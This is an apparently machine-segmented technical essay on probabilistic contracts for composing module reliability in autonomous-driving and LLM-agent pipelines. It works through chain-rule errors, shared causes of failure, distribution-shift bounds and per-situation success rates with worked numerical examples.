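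For this reason, the algorithm returns "unknown" rather than "false" when it finds a solution. It is sound, since "true" is always correct, but incomplete, since it cannot confirm every target that the contracts ensure. In this example, the pointwise contracts ensure a success rate of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The averages ensure only 0.50, so the algorithm returns "unknown" for every target "over t" with 0.50 ≤ t < 0.56.

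The 2022 paper uses a target of "over 0.50" for a similar system and reports that the algorithm confirms it. However, its list of possible runs leaves out those in the last row of the table, where the backup works for its full two hours but the power still runs out too early. With those runs included, the algorithm would return "unknown". The conclusion is still correct, because the contracts ensure 0.56.

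The soundness proof in the 2023 paper uses the fact that a pointwise bound applies to every subset of the admissible inputs, but the algorithm applies the bound only to the full set. Applying it also to the runs where the main generator lasted six hours would add an inequality requiring the backup to work on at least 80% of those runs. This would remove the spurious solution and confirm every target below 0.56.

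### Assumptions that are themselves probabilities

Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, in *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (2010), use a contract that fits none of the three readings. Its assumption concerns how often A occurs across runs. A module satisfies the contract if, in every system that contains it,

P(A) ≥ pA implies P(G) ≥ pG.

The modules are probabilistic automata, state machines in which a scheduler chooses among the available actions and chance then determines the next state. The contract must hold for every possible scheduler. The modules can have internal randomness, whereas the contracts of Delahaye and Caillaud apply to modules whose only randomness comes from their inputs.

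If the upstream module ensures P(A) ≥ pA and the downstream module satisfies the contract above, the pipeline ensures P(G) ≥ pG, with no need to multiply probabilities. To prove this, take any scheduler for the whole pipeline and consider only the upstream module's part of its behaviour. The upstream guarantee covers that part, so P(A) ≥ pA. The probability of A is the same when we consider the downstream module, so the downstream contract applies and gives P(G) ≥ pG. In a longer pipeline, each module's guarantee, including its probability, becomes the next module's assumption.

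In the paper's example, a controller shuts down a device after detecting a problem. It should send a warning first, but omits it with probability 0.2. The device always powers down correctly after a warning, and does so 90% of the time without one. A is the event that the warning comes before the shutdown signal, and G is the event that the device does not fail. The overall success rate is

0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98.

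The device therefore satisfies the contract with pA = 0.8 and pG = 0.98. The chain rule gives 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.80 because it counts only the runs where the warning was sent and the device powered down correctly. Both figures are correct, but they are probabilities of different events. Kwiatkowska and colleagues get the higher figure by including what the device does when no warning is sent, which a conditional contract does not specify.

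*Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2025) gives a three-module example in which a sender passes messages through a broadcast channel to a receiver.

| Module | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | None | P(collision) < 0.1 |
| Broadcast channel | P(collision) < 0.1 | P(broadcast) ≥ 0.8 |
| Receiver | P(broadcast) ≥ 0.8 | P(received) ≥ 0.7 |

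The pipeline delivers a message with probability at least 0.7. Multiplying 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 would give 0.504, which is needlessly low, because the receiver's 0.7 already accounts for messages lost earlier.

The opposite mistake is unsafe. Suppose the channel broadcasts 80% of the messages that avoid a collision, and the receiver picks up 70% of those broadcast. These conditional rates guarantee only 0.504, but an engineer who mistook them for the other kind of contract would report 0.7.

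Conditional rates can also give the figure of 0.7. If collided messages are always lost, and the receiver gets only messages that the channel broadcast, rates of 0.889 for the channel and 0.875 for the receiver are enough, because 0.9 × 0.889 × 0.875 = 0.70. The two kinds of contract differ when an upstream module falls short. If the channel broadcasts only 79% of messages, the receiver's assumption fails and its contract gives no bound, whereas a conditional rate of 0.875 would still guarantee 0.79 × 0.875 = 0.69.

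Bounds composed in this way can be exact or very loose. Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested their rules on a protocol in which several processes must agree on a value, and the composed bounds equalled the exact results wherever they could compute both. For one version with three processes, composition took 30 seconds instead of more than five hours. These calculations also used a separate rule for modules that act independently. For a protocol that assigns network addresses to new devices, the composed bound on the error probability was 0.00031 with two probes per address, while the exact value was 0.00002. With eight probes, the bound was more than 9,000 times the exact value.

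The 2010 rules cover safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. *Compositional Probabilistic Verification through Multi-Objective Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2013) extends them to events that must eventually happen and to expected values of quantities such as waiting time. We can then assume that the upstream module eventually sends a request, after an expected wait of at most five seconds. The extended rules require every module to keep taking steps, since a module that stopped forever might never send the request.

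All these contracts treat the probabilities inside each module as known. Mertens and colleagues let these probabilities depend on unknown parameters, such as the amount of interference on a network, and one parameter can affect several modules. If the upstream guarantee holds for one set of parameter values and the downstream contract for another, the composed guarantee holds for the values in both sets. This guarantee may be too cautious. In one of their examples, it covers parameter values only up to 0.1, although the whole system meets its requirement up to at least 1/9.

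*Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) covers the case where engineers know only a range for each probability, such as a sensor failure rate between 1% and 3%. The composition rules still work if the true rate is allowed to change from step to step, depending on what has happened so far. They do not carry over directly if the rate is unknown but fixed. Treating a fixed rate as variable still gives a valid bound, but the bound may be lower than necessary because it also accounts for changes in the rate that never occur.

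## When does an independence assumption come back unnoticed?

Developers often have to test the planner before the perception module is ready. They use recorded runs and replace perception's estimates with distances measured by survey equipment, so every input is correct. An engineer may then take the planner's success rate in this test as P(S2 | S1) and multiply it by perception's success rate. This calculation needs an extra condition, even though it looks like the chain rule.

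Let A be the event that the planner receives a correct distance, which is certain in this test. Let S1 be the event that perception would have succeeded on the same recording. The test measures P(S2 | A) over all the recordings, but the chain rule needs the planner's success rate on the recordings where S1 occurs. If the planner does equally well with any distance inside the permitted error, the two rates agree exactly when

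P(S2 | A, S1) = P(S2 | A).

This interface condition is a form of conditional independence. When the planner has a correct distance, its chance of success must not depend on whether perception would have succeeded.

The condition can fail when something affects both modules without passing through the interface between them. Perception's success is then evidence about that shared cause, and so about how well the planner will do.

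### An unsafe error on highways and in cities

Suppose half of all runs are on highways and half are in cities. Perception is easy on highways because there is little clutter, but the planner has little time to act at high speeds. In cities, perception is harder, but low speeds make planning easy. Within each road type, the two modules succeed independently.

| Road type | Share of runs | Perception succeeds | Planner succeeds | Both succeed |
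|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.792 |
| City | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.594 |
| All runs | 1.00 | 0.795 | 0.895 | 0.693 |

Tested alone on correct distances, the planner scores 0.895. But 62.3% of perception's successes happen on highways, where the planner is weak, so the rate that the chain rule needs is

P(S2 | S1) = 0.623 × 0.80 + 0.377 × 0.99 = 0.872.

An engineer who uses the test score claims a pipeline success rate of 0.795 × 0.895 = 0.712. The true rate is 0.795 × 0.872 = 0.693. If the requirement were 0.70, the engineer would approve a pipeline that doesn't meet it.

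For the same two scores, the union bound gives 0.795 + 0.895 − 1 = 0.690, which is valid and in this case very close to the true value. The union bound is the safer choice for an engineer who has only separate test results.

If the recordings include the camera images, the developers can get a better estimate by running perception on them and scoring the planner only on the recordings where perception succeeds. This gives 0.872. Adding the road type to the interface also helps, provided that the developers report a separate success rate for each type. The engineer can then weight those rates by how often each type occurs among perception's successes. A single average of 0.895 would still be wrong, even if the planner received the road type.

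A shared cause can also get past a formal check. Delahaye and Caillaud's theory bans shared random inputs, but its combined contract gives the separate inputs a product distribution, which treats them as independent. Suppose perception's contract lists visual clutter as its random input, and the planner's contract lists the car's speed. The contracts pass the check because these are different variables, and the theory multiplies their levels to get 0.712. But road type influences both clutter and speed, so the product distribution doesn't describe real roads. The theory does prevent the planner's contract from treating the distance as a random input with its own distribution, because perception controls it.

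### The same condition for software agents

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* examines a version of the interface condition for agents that run on language models. The first version of its framework combined two agents' contracts by multiplying three probabilities, one for each agent and one for an acceptable handoff between them. That step relied on a condition called C5:

P(second succeeds | first succeeds, handoff acceptable) = P(second succeeds | handoff acceptable).

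C5 justifies the product if the handoff's factor is its success rate given that the first agent succeeded, and the second agent's factor is its success rate given an acceptable handoff. Four other conditions cover matters such as compatible data types and consistent rules about what each agent may do, but none of them deals with shared causes of failure.

The researchers preregistered their main experiment, fixing the hypotheses, sample sizes and main statistic before seeing any results. They recorded the plan in their own code repository and acknowledge that an outside registry would have been stronger evidence. The 18,000 handoff missions came from retail and finance, with tasks such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit. Ordinary code decided whether each agent had met the mandatory terms of its contract. A language model judge could have made errors that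 affected both agents' scores.

The first agent ran Mistral Small 24B. The second ran either the same model, Ministral 8B (smaller, from the same vendor), or Gemma 3 12B (from a different vendor). The overlap in the table below is the number of missions both agents failed divided by the number that at least one failed. The odds ratio is the second agent's odds of failing when the first has failed, divided by its odds of failing when the first has succeeded.

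| Second agent's model | At least one failed | Both failed | Overlap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 2,418 | 2,177 | 90.0% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B | 3,112 | 2,289 | 73.6% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2,501 | 1,987 | 79.4% | 107 |

Changing the second agent's model cut the odds ratio by a factor of six or seven. The ratio also fell in two other layouts, one with two parallel agents and one with three agents and a majority vote. All six comparisons between a shared model and a substitute were statistically significant.

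Changing the vendor as well had no consistent effect. The researchers had predicted that dependence would fall when the same model was replaced by another from the same vendor, and fall again when the replacement came from a different vendor. In the main experiment, the odds ratio fell slightly at the second step, but by no more than chance could explain, and the overlap rose. In the parallel layout, the odds ratio fell significantly at that step, but the overlap hardly changed. The researchers report that their prediction failed. They tested only one substitute from each vendor group, so the result doesn't show that vendors are irrelevant in general.

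The overlap rose because Ministral 8B is a weaker model. It failed on 3,046 missions, and its partner failed on only 2,355. Even if Ministral had failed on every mission its partner failed, the overlap could not have exceeded 2,355/3,046 = 77.3%. The observed 73.6% is close to that limit. For Gemma the limit was 97.2%. The researchers preferred the odds ratio because it has no such limit, although they chose it after seeing the reversal. Their preregistered statistic also showed less dependence with Gemma than with a second copy of Mistral.

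Two of the three agents in the majority-vote layout served as a control because they always ran Mistral Small 24B while the third agent's model changed. The overlap between these two agents stayed between 83% and 85%, and none of 15 statistical comparisons showed a significant difference. This makes it unlikely that changes in the missions or the computing service caused the main result. Each substitution changed both the third agent's model and its strength, so the control can't separate those two effects.

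These results rule out multiplying the agents' marginal success rates, but they don't test C5 directly, because C5 concerns only missions with an acceptable handoff and the published counts cover all missions. If every failure by the first agent also spoiled the handoff, the two agents could often fail together even if C5 held. The stronger reason to doubt C5 is that agents also failed on the same missions when they worked separately, so some missions must be hard for both. A handoff can look acceptable even when the mission is hard.

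### Replacing the first agent

A secondary part of the experiment shows that a conditional success rate measured with one first agent can be wrong for another. When both agents ran Mistral Small 24B, the second succeeded on 98.6% of the missions where the first did. The researchers also scored 1,901 missions with a stronger model, Grok 4.5, as the first agent and the same Mistral model as the second. Grok failed on 33 missions, and Mistral failed on those 33 and 80 others. Mistral's conditional success rate was therefore 1,788/1,868 = 95.7%.

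Suppose an engineer upgrades the first agent from Mistral to Grok but keeps the old conditional rate. The predicted success rate is then 0.983 × 0.986 = 0.969, but the pair succeeded on 94.1% of missions. Its failure rate of 5.9% is almost twice the predicted 3.1%.

A likely explanation is that a Mistral agent's success is a sign that the mission suits Mistral models, while Grok also succeeds on missions that are hard for them. The second agent's overall success rate still rose, from 62.8% to 94.1%, which suggests that Grok's better work made the second agent's task easier. So the upgrade improved the pipeline but also made the old conditional rate too optimistic. The two sets of missions were separate draws from the same task generators, and the researchers lost 99 of the planned Grok missions, almost all because of rate limits.

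### When dependence helps and when it hurts

As in the fog example, when modules tend to fail on the same runs, a series pipeline fails less often than it would if the failures were independent, but a module and its backup fail together more often.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* proves both statements for two components, but some of its wording confuses them. Its third hypothesis describes the product of success rates as "anti-conservative" (unsafe), yet predicts that the observed success rate will exceed the product, which would make the product a safe lower bound. The paper also warns against multiplying success rates for two agents in series because the agents fail together so often. Frequent joint failure is a good reason to distrust a backup that runs the same model, but in a series it makes the product too low.

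With three or more modules, the product of the individual success rates can overestimate the joint success rate even when every pair of modules is positively dependent. Suppose three modules each succeed on 90% of runs, and each pair succeeds together on 81.1%, slightly more than the 81% expected under independence. All three could succeed together on only 72.2% of runs, which is less than the product, 72.9%. The product is a lower bound if each module's success is positively correlated with the joint success of all the modules after it.

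As Bensalem and colleagues say, assuming independence is pessimistic for their care robot, because it overestimates the probability that at least one layer fails. They write that it "overestimates the joint failure probability", but joint failure usually means that the layers fail together, and independence underestimates the probability of that.

The calculation in an appendix to the same paper holds the marginal rates fixed, so the robot's true risk falls as pairs of layers fail together more often, contrary to the appendix's claim that it increases. With the paper's figures, the success probability is 0.826 when each pair fails together on 2% of runs, and between 0.83 and 0.85 when each pair does so on 3%, depending on how often all three layers fail at once. More frequent joint failures would increase the risk if they were added to the existing failures, but then the marginal success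 rates would drop too.

### Bounds without a model of dependence

Engineers can also model the dependence between components. One common model assumes that a single hidden factor, such as the difficulty of a mission, affects every component, and that the components succeed or fail independently once that factor is fixed. The second assumption brings independence back, and data on single components and pairs may not be enough to test it.

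*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* shows this problem in a three-component example. The success rates of the single components and pairs allow a joint success rate as low as 33.0%, but the hidden-factor model fitted to those rates implies 39.2%. The researchers simulated data from a distribution with the 33.0% joint rate and used the fitted model to calculate lower bounds that should have been valid 95% of the time. With 250 runs per simulation, the bound was valid in 72 of 200 simulations. With 2,000 runs, it was valid in only 2 of 200, because the extra data narrowed the uncertainty around the wrong number. When the data came from a hidden-factor model, the bounds were valid about 95% of the time.

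The researchers instead consider every joint distribution consistent with the measurements. As in the generator example, each pattern of success and failure gets an unknown probability, and four agents have 2⁴ = 16 patterns. Here the measured rates constrain those probabilities. For example, the probabilities of the patterns in which agents 1 and 2 both succeed must add up to the measured rate at which those two succeed together. A linear program minimizes or maximizes a sum under such constraints, and the researchers use one to find the lowest possible probability that all four agents succeed.

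Because the measured rates come from a limited sample, the method replaces each one with a confidence interval. It makes the intervals wide enough that, with at least 95% probability, they all contain the true rates. When they do, the true joint distribution is one of the candidates. The certified floor is the minimum success rate over all candidates, so it cannot then exceed the true success rate, however the agents' failures are related.

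The researchers applied the method to their four agents, which ran the same model and succeeded together on 53.3% of the 717 missions.

| Rates supplied to the method | Possible range if the rates were exact | Certified floor |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent and each pair (10 rates) | 0.508 to 0.557 | 0.246 |
| Also each group of three (14 rates) | 0.527 to 0.534 | 0.412 |

Adding the four rates for groups of three raised the certified floor by almost 17 percentage points. Most of the remaining gap comes from the limited sample, since exact rates would guarantee at least 0.527. Adding rates doesn't always raise the floor, because the method must widen every interval to keep overall confidence at 95%. Engineers can avoid this by setting the widths in advance for the largest set of rates they might use. In this experiment, doing so lowered the ten-rate floor from 0.246 to 0.236.

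The four agents had all attempted the same missions, so the researchers could also count their joint successes directly. A standard 95% lower bound from that count is about 0.50, well above 0.412. The linear program is useful when engineers have tested smaller groups of modules together but never the full set. It becomes impractical for long pipelines because each extra module doubles the number of patterns, which reaches about 10¹⁵ for fifty modules.

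The certificate still assumes that the missions are independent of one another and come from a single distribution. The researchers looked for dependence between successive missions and found little. As a stress test, they assumed that the 717 missions held only as much information as 478 independent ones, a larger reduction than any they had measured. This lowered the certified floor from 0.412 to 0.385.

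## What is lost when a contract is estimated on the upstream module's typical outputs?

An average contract is a claim about one distribution of inputs. Vin and colleagues make this explicit by defining a contract's probability relative to a given distribution over runs. If the planner's developers measure P(S2 | S1) on ordinary drives, the result holds for the mix of weather, roads and perception errors on those drives, but it can be wrong for another mix even if the planner hasn't changed.

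### Three sources of test inputs

Ground truth is the correct value of whatever the upstream module estimates, such as the surveyed distances described earlier. A planner's success rate on ground truth is an average over exact inputs only, so it supports an average contract that assumes the distance is exact. Real perception modules hardly ever satisfy that assumption. To extend the result to errors of up to a metre, the developers need separate evidence that such errors don't affect the planner.

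The upstream module's own successful outputs suit the chain rule better, because scoring the planner on them measures P(S2 | S1) directly. This test supports an average contract for this perception module on drives like the recorded ones. If the developers also count how often perception fails, they can calculate the implication probability, but they still can't claim a pointwise contract.

The recordings must also be ones the perception module wasn't trained on, since learned modules usually do better on their training data. *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs* (Xu, Chambon and colleagues, 2023) reports that a module that draws road maps from camera images scored 94.7 out of 100 on its training recordings and 62.8 on new ones. A planner tested on the training recordings would have received unusually good maps.

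Developers can instead generate inputs spread over the whole admissible set, covering every kind of weather, every speed and every error of up to a metre. The average over such a test depends on how the developers chose the inputs. If half of the generated runs are foggy, the planner in the fog example scores 0.845, but that isn't its success rate on any real road with less fog. The test can reveal inputs on which the planner does badly, which a pointwise contract has to rule out. But a finite test can't try every input, so a pointwise contract also needs an argument about the inputs left untested. The developers might prove, for example, that the planner's success probability changes little between neighbouring inputs.

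### More fog, or better perception

Suppose the developers used perception's own successful outputs and obtained 0.941, the correct conditional rate for the original fog example. The company then starts selling the car in a region where fog occurs on 40% of runs instead of 20%. Nobody has changed either module. Perception now succeeds on 0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.914 of runs, and 35% of those successes are foggy, up from 16.8%. The planner's conditional success rate becomes

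P(S2 | S1) = 0.650 × 0.99 + 0.350 × 0.70 = 0.888.

If fog stays at 20% but an upgrade lets perception succeed on 98% of foggy runs instead of 80%, perception's overall success rate rises to 0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.98 = 0.988. More foggy runs now reach the planner with a correct distance, and the planner is weak in fog, so its conditional success rate falls to 0.932.

| Situation | Perception's success rate | Planner's conditional rate | Product using the old 0.941 | True joint rate |
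|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.941 | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| Fog on 40% of runs | 0.914 | 0.888 | 0.860 | 0.812 |
| Perception upgraded in fog | 0.988 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.921 |

The upgrade improves the pipeline, but by less than the old rate predicts. In a thousand runs, it turns 36 perception failures into successes, all in fog. The planner succeeds on 70% of them, which adds 25 joint successes. Multiplying 36 by the old rate of 0.941 would predict 34.

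The old rate can also be too low. In the earlier example with highways and cities, perception is weak in cities and the planner is strong there. If an upgrade raises perception's success rate in cities from 0.60 to 0.90, the planner's conditional rate rises from 0.872 to 0.890, and an engineer who keeps the old figure underestimates the pipeline's success rate. The direction of the error depends on how well the planner handles the runs that perception newly gets right, so the engineer can't determine it from the two success rates alone.

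A contract estimated in this way therefore applies only to a particular pair of modules under the conditions in which they ran together. The planner's developers can't measure it once and use it for every customer. Someone has to estimate it again when either module changes or when the car moves to new roads or weather. The software agents described earlier showed the same effect when a stronger first agent replaced the original one.

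### Two bounds on the loss

An engineer who knows how far the inputs have shifted can limit the damage without a new test. Let T(x) be the share of input x among the admissible test inputs, and O(x) its share among the inputs that follow an upstream success in operation. Let f(x) be the planner's probability of failure on input x. The failure rates in the test and in operation are

δ = Σ T(x) × f(x) and δ' = Σ O(x) × f(x).

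Both formulas use the same f, so the bounds require the planner to fail as often on each input in operation as in the test. Only the frequencies of the inputs may change.

The total variation distance between T and O is the smallest share of test inputs that we would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. It equals the sum of O(x) − T(x) over all inputs that have become more common. To bound δ', start from the difference

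δ' − δ = Σ (O(x) − T(x)) × f(x).

Inputs that have become rarer contribute zero or less, so leaving them out can only increase the sum. For the remaining inputs, f(x) is at most 1. The difference is therefore at most the total variation distance, and

δ' ≤ δ + total variation distance.

The other bound uses ratios. Suppose no input has become more than κ times as likely, so that O(x) ≤ κ × T(x) for every x. Then

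δ' = Σ O(x) × f(x) ≤ κ × Σ T(x) × f(x) = κδ.

An earlier result is a special case of this bound. If an upstream guarantee covers only a share s of the admissible inputs, each of those inputs becomes 1/s times as likely, so κ = 1/s and the failure rate is at most δ/s.

In the fog example, the planner's failure rate depends only on the weather, so we can treat clear and foggy as two inputs. The test failure rate δ is 0.059.

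| Change | Total variation distance | κ | δ + distance | κδ | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog on 40% of runs | 0.182 | 2.08 | 0.241 | 0.122 | 0.112 |
| Perception upgraded in fog | 0.030 | 1.18 | 0.089 | 0.069 | 0.068 |

The ratio bound is close to the truth because most of the planner's failures happen in fog, the condition that became more common. The distance bound is loose because it allows for a planner that always fails on the additional foggy runs. A pointwise contract tightens the distance bound. If the planner succeeds at least 70% of the time on every admissible input, then f(x) is at most 0.30, and we need to add only 0.30 times the distance. For the region with more fog, this gives 0.059 + 0.30 × 0.182 = 0.113.

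For very reliable modules, the distance bound is often useless. If a planner fails once in 100,000 test runs and 1% of the inputs change, the distance bound allows a failure rate of slightly over 1%, a thousand times the test result. The ratio bound is useless when operation includes a kind of input that never occurred in the test, because κ is then infinite. An engineer can combine the two bounds by treating the new kinds of input separately. If they make up a share η of operating inputs, and every other input is at most κ times as likely as in the test, the failure rate is at most κδ + η.

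Both bounds can fail if the description of the input leaves out a shared cause. Suppose the engineer compares only the true and estimated distances, and finds that their distribution is the same in the foggier region. The total variation distance is then 0 and κ is 1, so both bounds on the failure rate are 0.059. The true rate is 0.112, because the planner fails more often there at the same distances. Including the weather in the description restores the condition.

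Broad categories cause a milder version of this problem. The calculation for the upgraded perception module assumed that the planner succeeds on 70% of foggy runs, no matter which ones reach it. But the 36 additional runs that reach the planner after the upgrade may have the densest fog, since the old module failed on them. If the planner succeeds on only half of those, the joint success rate is 0.914 instead of 0.921. To use the bounds here, the engineer would need to know how dense the fog was on each run.

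### Why rare admissible inputs stay untested

A perception module whose errors are usually small rarely produces one close to the permitted limit. Suppose only one in a thousand of its successful estimates is off by more than 0.9 metres, and the planner fails on exactly these estimates. A test on 1,000 successful outputs has a 37% chance of including none of them. Even a test on a million would give a failure rate of only about 0.1%, which would be correct for this pair of modules.

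The weakness matters when the rare inputs become common. If a cheaper camera puts a tenth of the successful estimates in this range, κ is 100 and the planner's failure rate rises to 10%. The new perception module may still have the same success rate as the old one, since an error of 0.95 metres counts as a success. Later modules may also amplify errors near the limit.

More testing of the same kind is an inefficient way to find such problems. Most test runs use inputs the planner has already handled many times, and the number of runs on a rare input grows only in proportion to its frequency. An average score also gives developers little reason to fix a rare weakness, because the fix barely changes the score.

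### Forecasters that receive real tracks

Motion forecasting is a good place to look for this loss in real modules. A forecaster predicts where nearby cars and pedestrians will be in the next few seconds so that the planner can avoid them. Its main input is a set of tracks, the recent positions of each road user, which an upstream tracker produces from camera or laser data. According to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025), benchmarks usually assume perfect tracks and test forecasters in isolation.

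Xu, Chambon and colleagues tested two forecasters, LaPred and AgentFormer, on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. They gave the forecasters the recordings' carefully annotated tracks first, and then the output of seven detection and tracking systems. A vehicle counted as detected if the system placed it within two metres of its true current position. A forecast for a detected vehicle counted as a miss if none of the predicted paths ended within four metres of the vehicle's true final position. The miss rate is therefore close to the forecaster's failure rate conditional on successful detection upstream.

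LaPred missed 11.5% of vehicles with the annotated tracks and between 15.0% and 17.8% with the seven systems. An engineer who used the 11.5% figure in the chain rule would underestimate the conditional failure rate by 23% to 35%. Confusion between vehicles explains little of the increase. LaPred missed 12.5% when it was given the true positions but a tracker decided which ones belonged to the same vehicle. In separate tests with simulated errors, misplaced positions degraded the predictions most.

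The two shift bounds don't help here. Exact tracks contain none of the errors in real tracks, so the test and operating inputs barely overlap, which makes the total variation distance close to 1 and κ effectively infinite.

AgentFormer's results were less regular. It missed 35.9% of vehicles when given annotated tracks, but slightly fewer, 35.3%, when given less accurate tracks from one of the seven systems. A likely explanation is selection. Judging by its published tracking scores, this system failed to detect about two-thirds of the annotated vehicles, and those it did detect may have been easier to forecast. *Valeo4Cast* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2024), a competition entry that combines separate detection, tracking and forecasting modules, warns that forecast errors can shrink when the detector overlooks the more difficult road users. A better detector would pass those road users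 on, and the forecaster's conditional success rate could then fall, as the planner's did after the upgrade in the fog example.

Because of this selection, a comparison between ground truth and tracker output mixes two changes. The inputs become less accurate, which usually raises the miss rate, and the set of vehicles becomes smaller and perhaps easier to forecast. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to score the forecaster on annotated tracks for only the vehicles each tracker detected.

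Ground-truth tests can also lead engineers to choose the wrong module. *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Trabelsi, Beveridge and Blanchard, 2021) compares a forecaster that uses tracks with one that is given only the positions of road users at each moment, not which positions belong to the same road user. With perfect tracks, the track-based forecaster had the smaller average error, 1.328 metres against 1.379. With a real tracker, its error grew to 1.478 metres, while the other forecaster's stayed the same. In simulations, the track-based forecaster became the less accurate of the two once about 0.8% of tracks contained a single mix-up between two road users.

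This suggests narrowing the interface so that fewer upstream errors can reach the downstream module. In *RealTraj*, Fujii, Saito and Hachiuma (2024) built a pedestrian forecaster that takes detections directly, without a tracker. Its contract would still have to cover missed and misplaced pedestrians, but not tracking errors. However, Trabelsi and colleagues also found that in crowded scenes with perfect tracks, the forecaster that did not use tracks lost more accuracy than the two track-based models they tested.

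### Training a module for its upstream partner

Developers can reduce the loss by training the forecaster on the tracker's actual output. The benefit varies widely between studies. When Xu, Chambon and colleagues retrained LaPred on the output of a laser-based tracker, its miss rate with that tracker fell from 16.6% to 14.3%, compared with 11.8% on ground truth. With one camera-based tracker, the miss rate fell only from 15.0% to 14.8%. The researchers suggest that the tracker's errors on its own training recordings differ from its errors on new ones, so the forecaster learns to correct the wrong errors.

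Xu, Zablocki and colleagues obtained a much larger gain with a different forecaster and dataset. Their main score, which also penalizes missing road users and detecting ones that don't exist, rose from 43.3 to 63.0 out of 100 after they trained the forecaster on the output of their own detector and tracker. Part of the gain came from learning types of movement that the earlier training data lacked, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of tracking errors alone.

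A forecaster trained for one tracker may do worse with another. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about pedestrian forecasters, which draw a region around each predicted position that should contain the pedestrian 95% of the time. On video of a street in Oxford, the regions drawn by VISTA, a forecaster trained on ground truth, contained the pedestrian only 25.6% of the time when it received real tracks. The figures for two other forecasters were 75% and 83%. Training VISTA on output from the tracker used in the test raised its figure to 73.2%.

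The researchers also trained VISTA on true tracks with artificial errors modelled on a tracker's mistakes, and had it imitate a second model that saw the clean tracks. This raised the figure to 86.2%, still short of 95%. Part of the gain came from larger regions, which averaged 8.0 square metres, compared with 4.0 for the version trained on tracker output. A planner that has to avoid those regions would have less room to drive.

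Training improves the downstream module, but it doesn't change what the contract covers. After retraining the forecaster, the developers must estimate its conditional success rate again, with the tracker that the car will use.

### Contracts for each operating condition

Separate contracts for clear weather and fog would have predicted both changes in the fog example. The engineer only has to redo the original weather table with the new share of fog or the new perception rate. For the region with more fog, the result is

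0.60 × 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.812,

and for the upgraded perception module it is

0.80 × 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.921.

Both figures are correct, and nobody had to test the planner again. The calculation works because, once we know the weather, learning that perception succeeded doesn't change our estimate of how the planner will perform. If the rescued runs have denser fog than the others, this is no longer true, and the engineer needs to either divide fog into finer categories or run a new test.

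Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, present a method for keeping such contracts up to date. They divide the conditions in which a system may operate into situations, such as "foggy, dawn or dusk". For each module and situation, the method stores an estimate of the success rate and a measure of its uncertainty, and updates both with new observations from the road. If the system is 80% sure it is in a given situation, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for that situation and 0.2 to the counts for the others.

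They applied the method to a camera-based object detector and about 24,650 appearances of people in a public set of driving images. Over all images, the detector found 65.3% of the people.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 |

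The last row accounts for fewer than one in a thousand observations. If the detector had missed all 22 people there, the overall success rate would still round to 65.3%. The estimate of 0.250 is slightly above the observed 5/22 because the method starts each situation with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With only 22 observations, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 10% and 44%. These observations show that the detector does badly in such conditions, but they are too few to support a useful contract.

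The method's overall estimate is also more cautious. Weighting the situations by frequency gave the same average success rate as pooling all the images, but about 21 times as much uncertainty on the method's own scale. Pooling treated the mix of situations as fixed and known.

The main problem is the number of situations. Ten conditions with two values each produce 1,024 combinations, many of which will contain hardly any data. Herd and colleagues' data contained one truck in fog at night, which the detector missed. The estimated success rate there was 0.33, which came mostly from the starting assumption. Broader situations would contain more data but could hide weaknesses, such as poor detection of people in dark clothing at night.

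The contracts also depend on sorting each observation into the correct situation. When Herd and colleagues wrongly labelled some clear daytime observations as foggy dawn, the estimate for foggy dawn rose visibly, because there were so few real foggy-dawn observations. The method assumes a constant failure rate within each situation and never discounts old evidence, so it reacts slowly if the detector gets worse. They tested it on single modules and left combining contracts along a pipeline to future work.

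### Deliberate sampling of borderline inputs

At the frequency in these images, collecting 1,000 observations of people in fog at dawn or dusk would require about 1.1 million observations in total. Developers can collect them sooner by seeking out or simulating such conditions. For a planner, they can also add chosen errors to correct distances, including many just under the permitted limit of one metre.

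A deliberately chosen test no longer has the frequencies of ordinary operation, but the developers can correct for this by weighting. Suppose they test the planner on 500 clear and 500 foggy runs where perception succeeded. It fails on 5 of the clear runs and 150 of the foggy ones. For the original region, where 16.8% of perception's successes are foggy, the estimated failure rate is

0.832 × 5/500 + 0.168 × 150/500 = 0.059.

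For the foggier region, the same test results give

0.650 × 5/500 + 0.350 × 150/500 = 0.112.

In general, each test run gets the weight O(x)/T(x), where T(x) is now the share that the developers chose. Every input that can occur in operation must have some chance of being in the test. If a few runs receive very large weights, the estimate depends mainly on those runs and becomes unreliable.

When nobody knows in advance which upstream errors are dangerous, testers can search for them. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) does this with perception error models, which are statistical descriptions of a perception module's mistakes. Its adaptive sampling uses the results so far to choose the next inputs, so that more runs test errors that bring the vehicle close to a violation.

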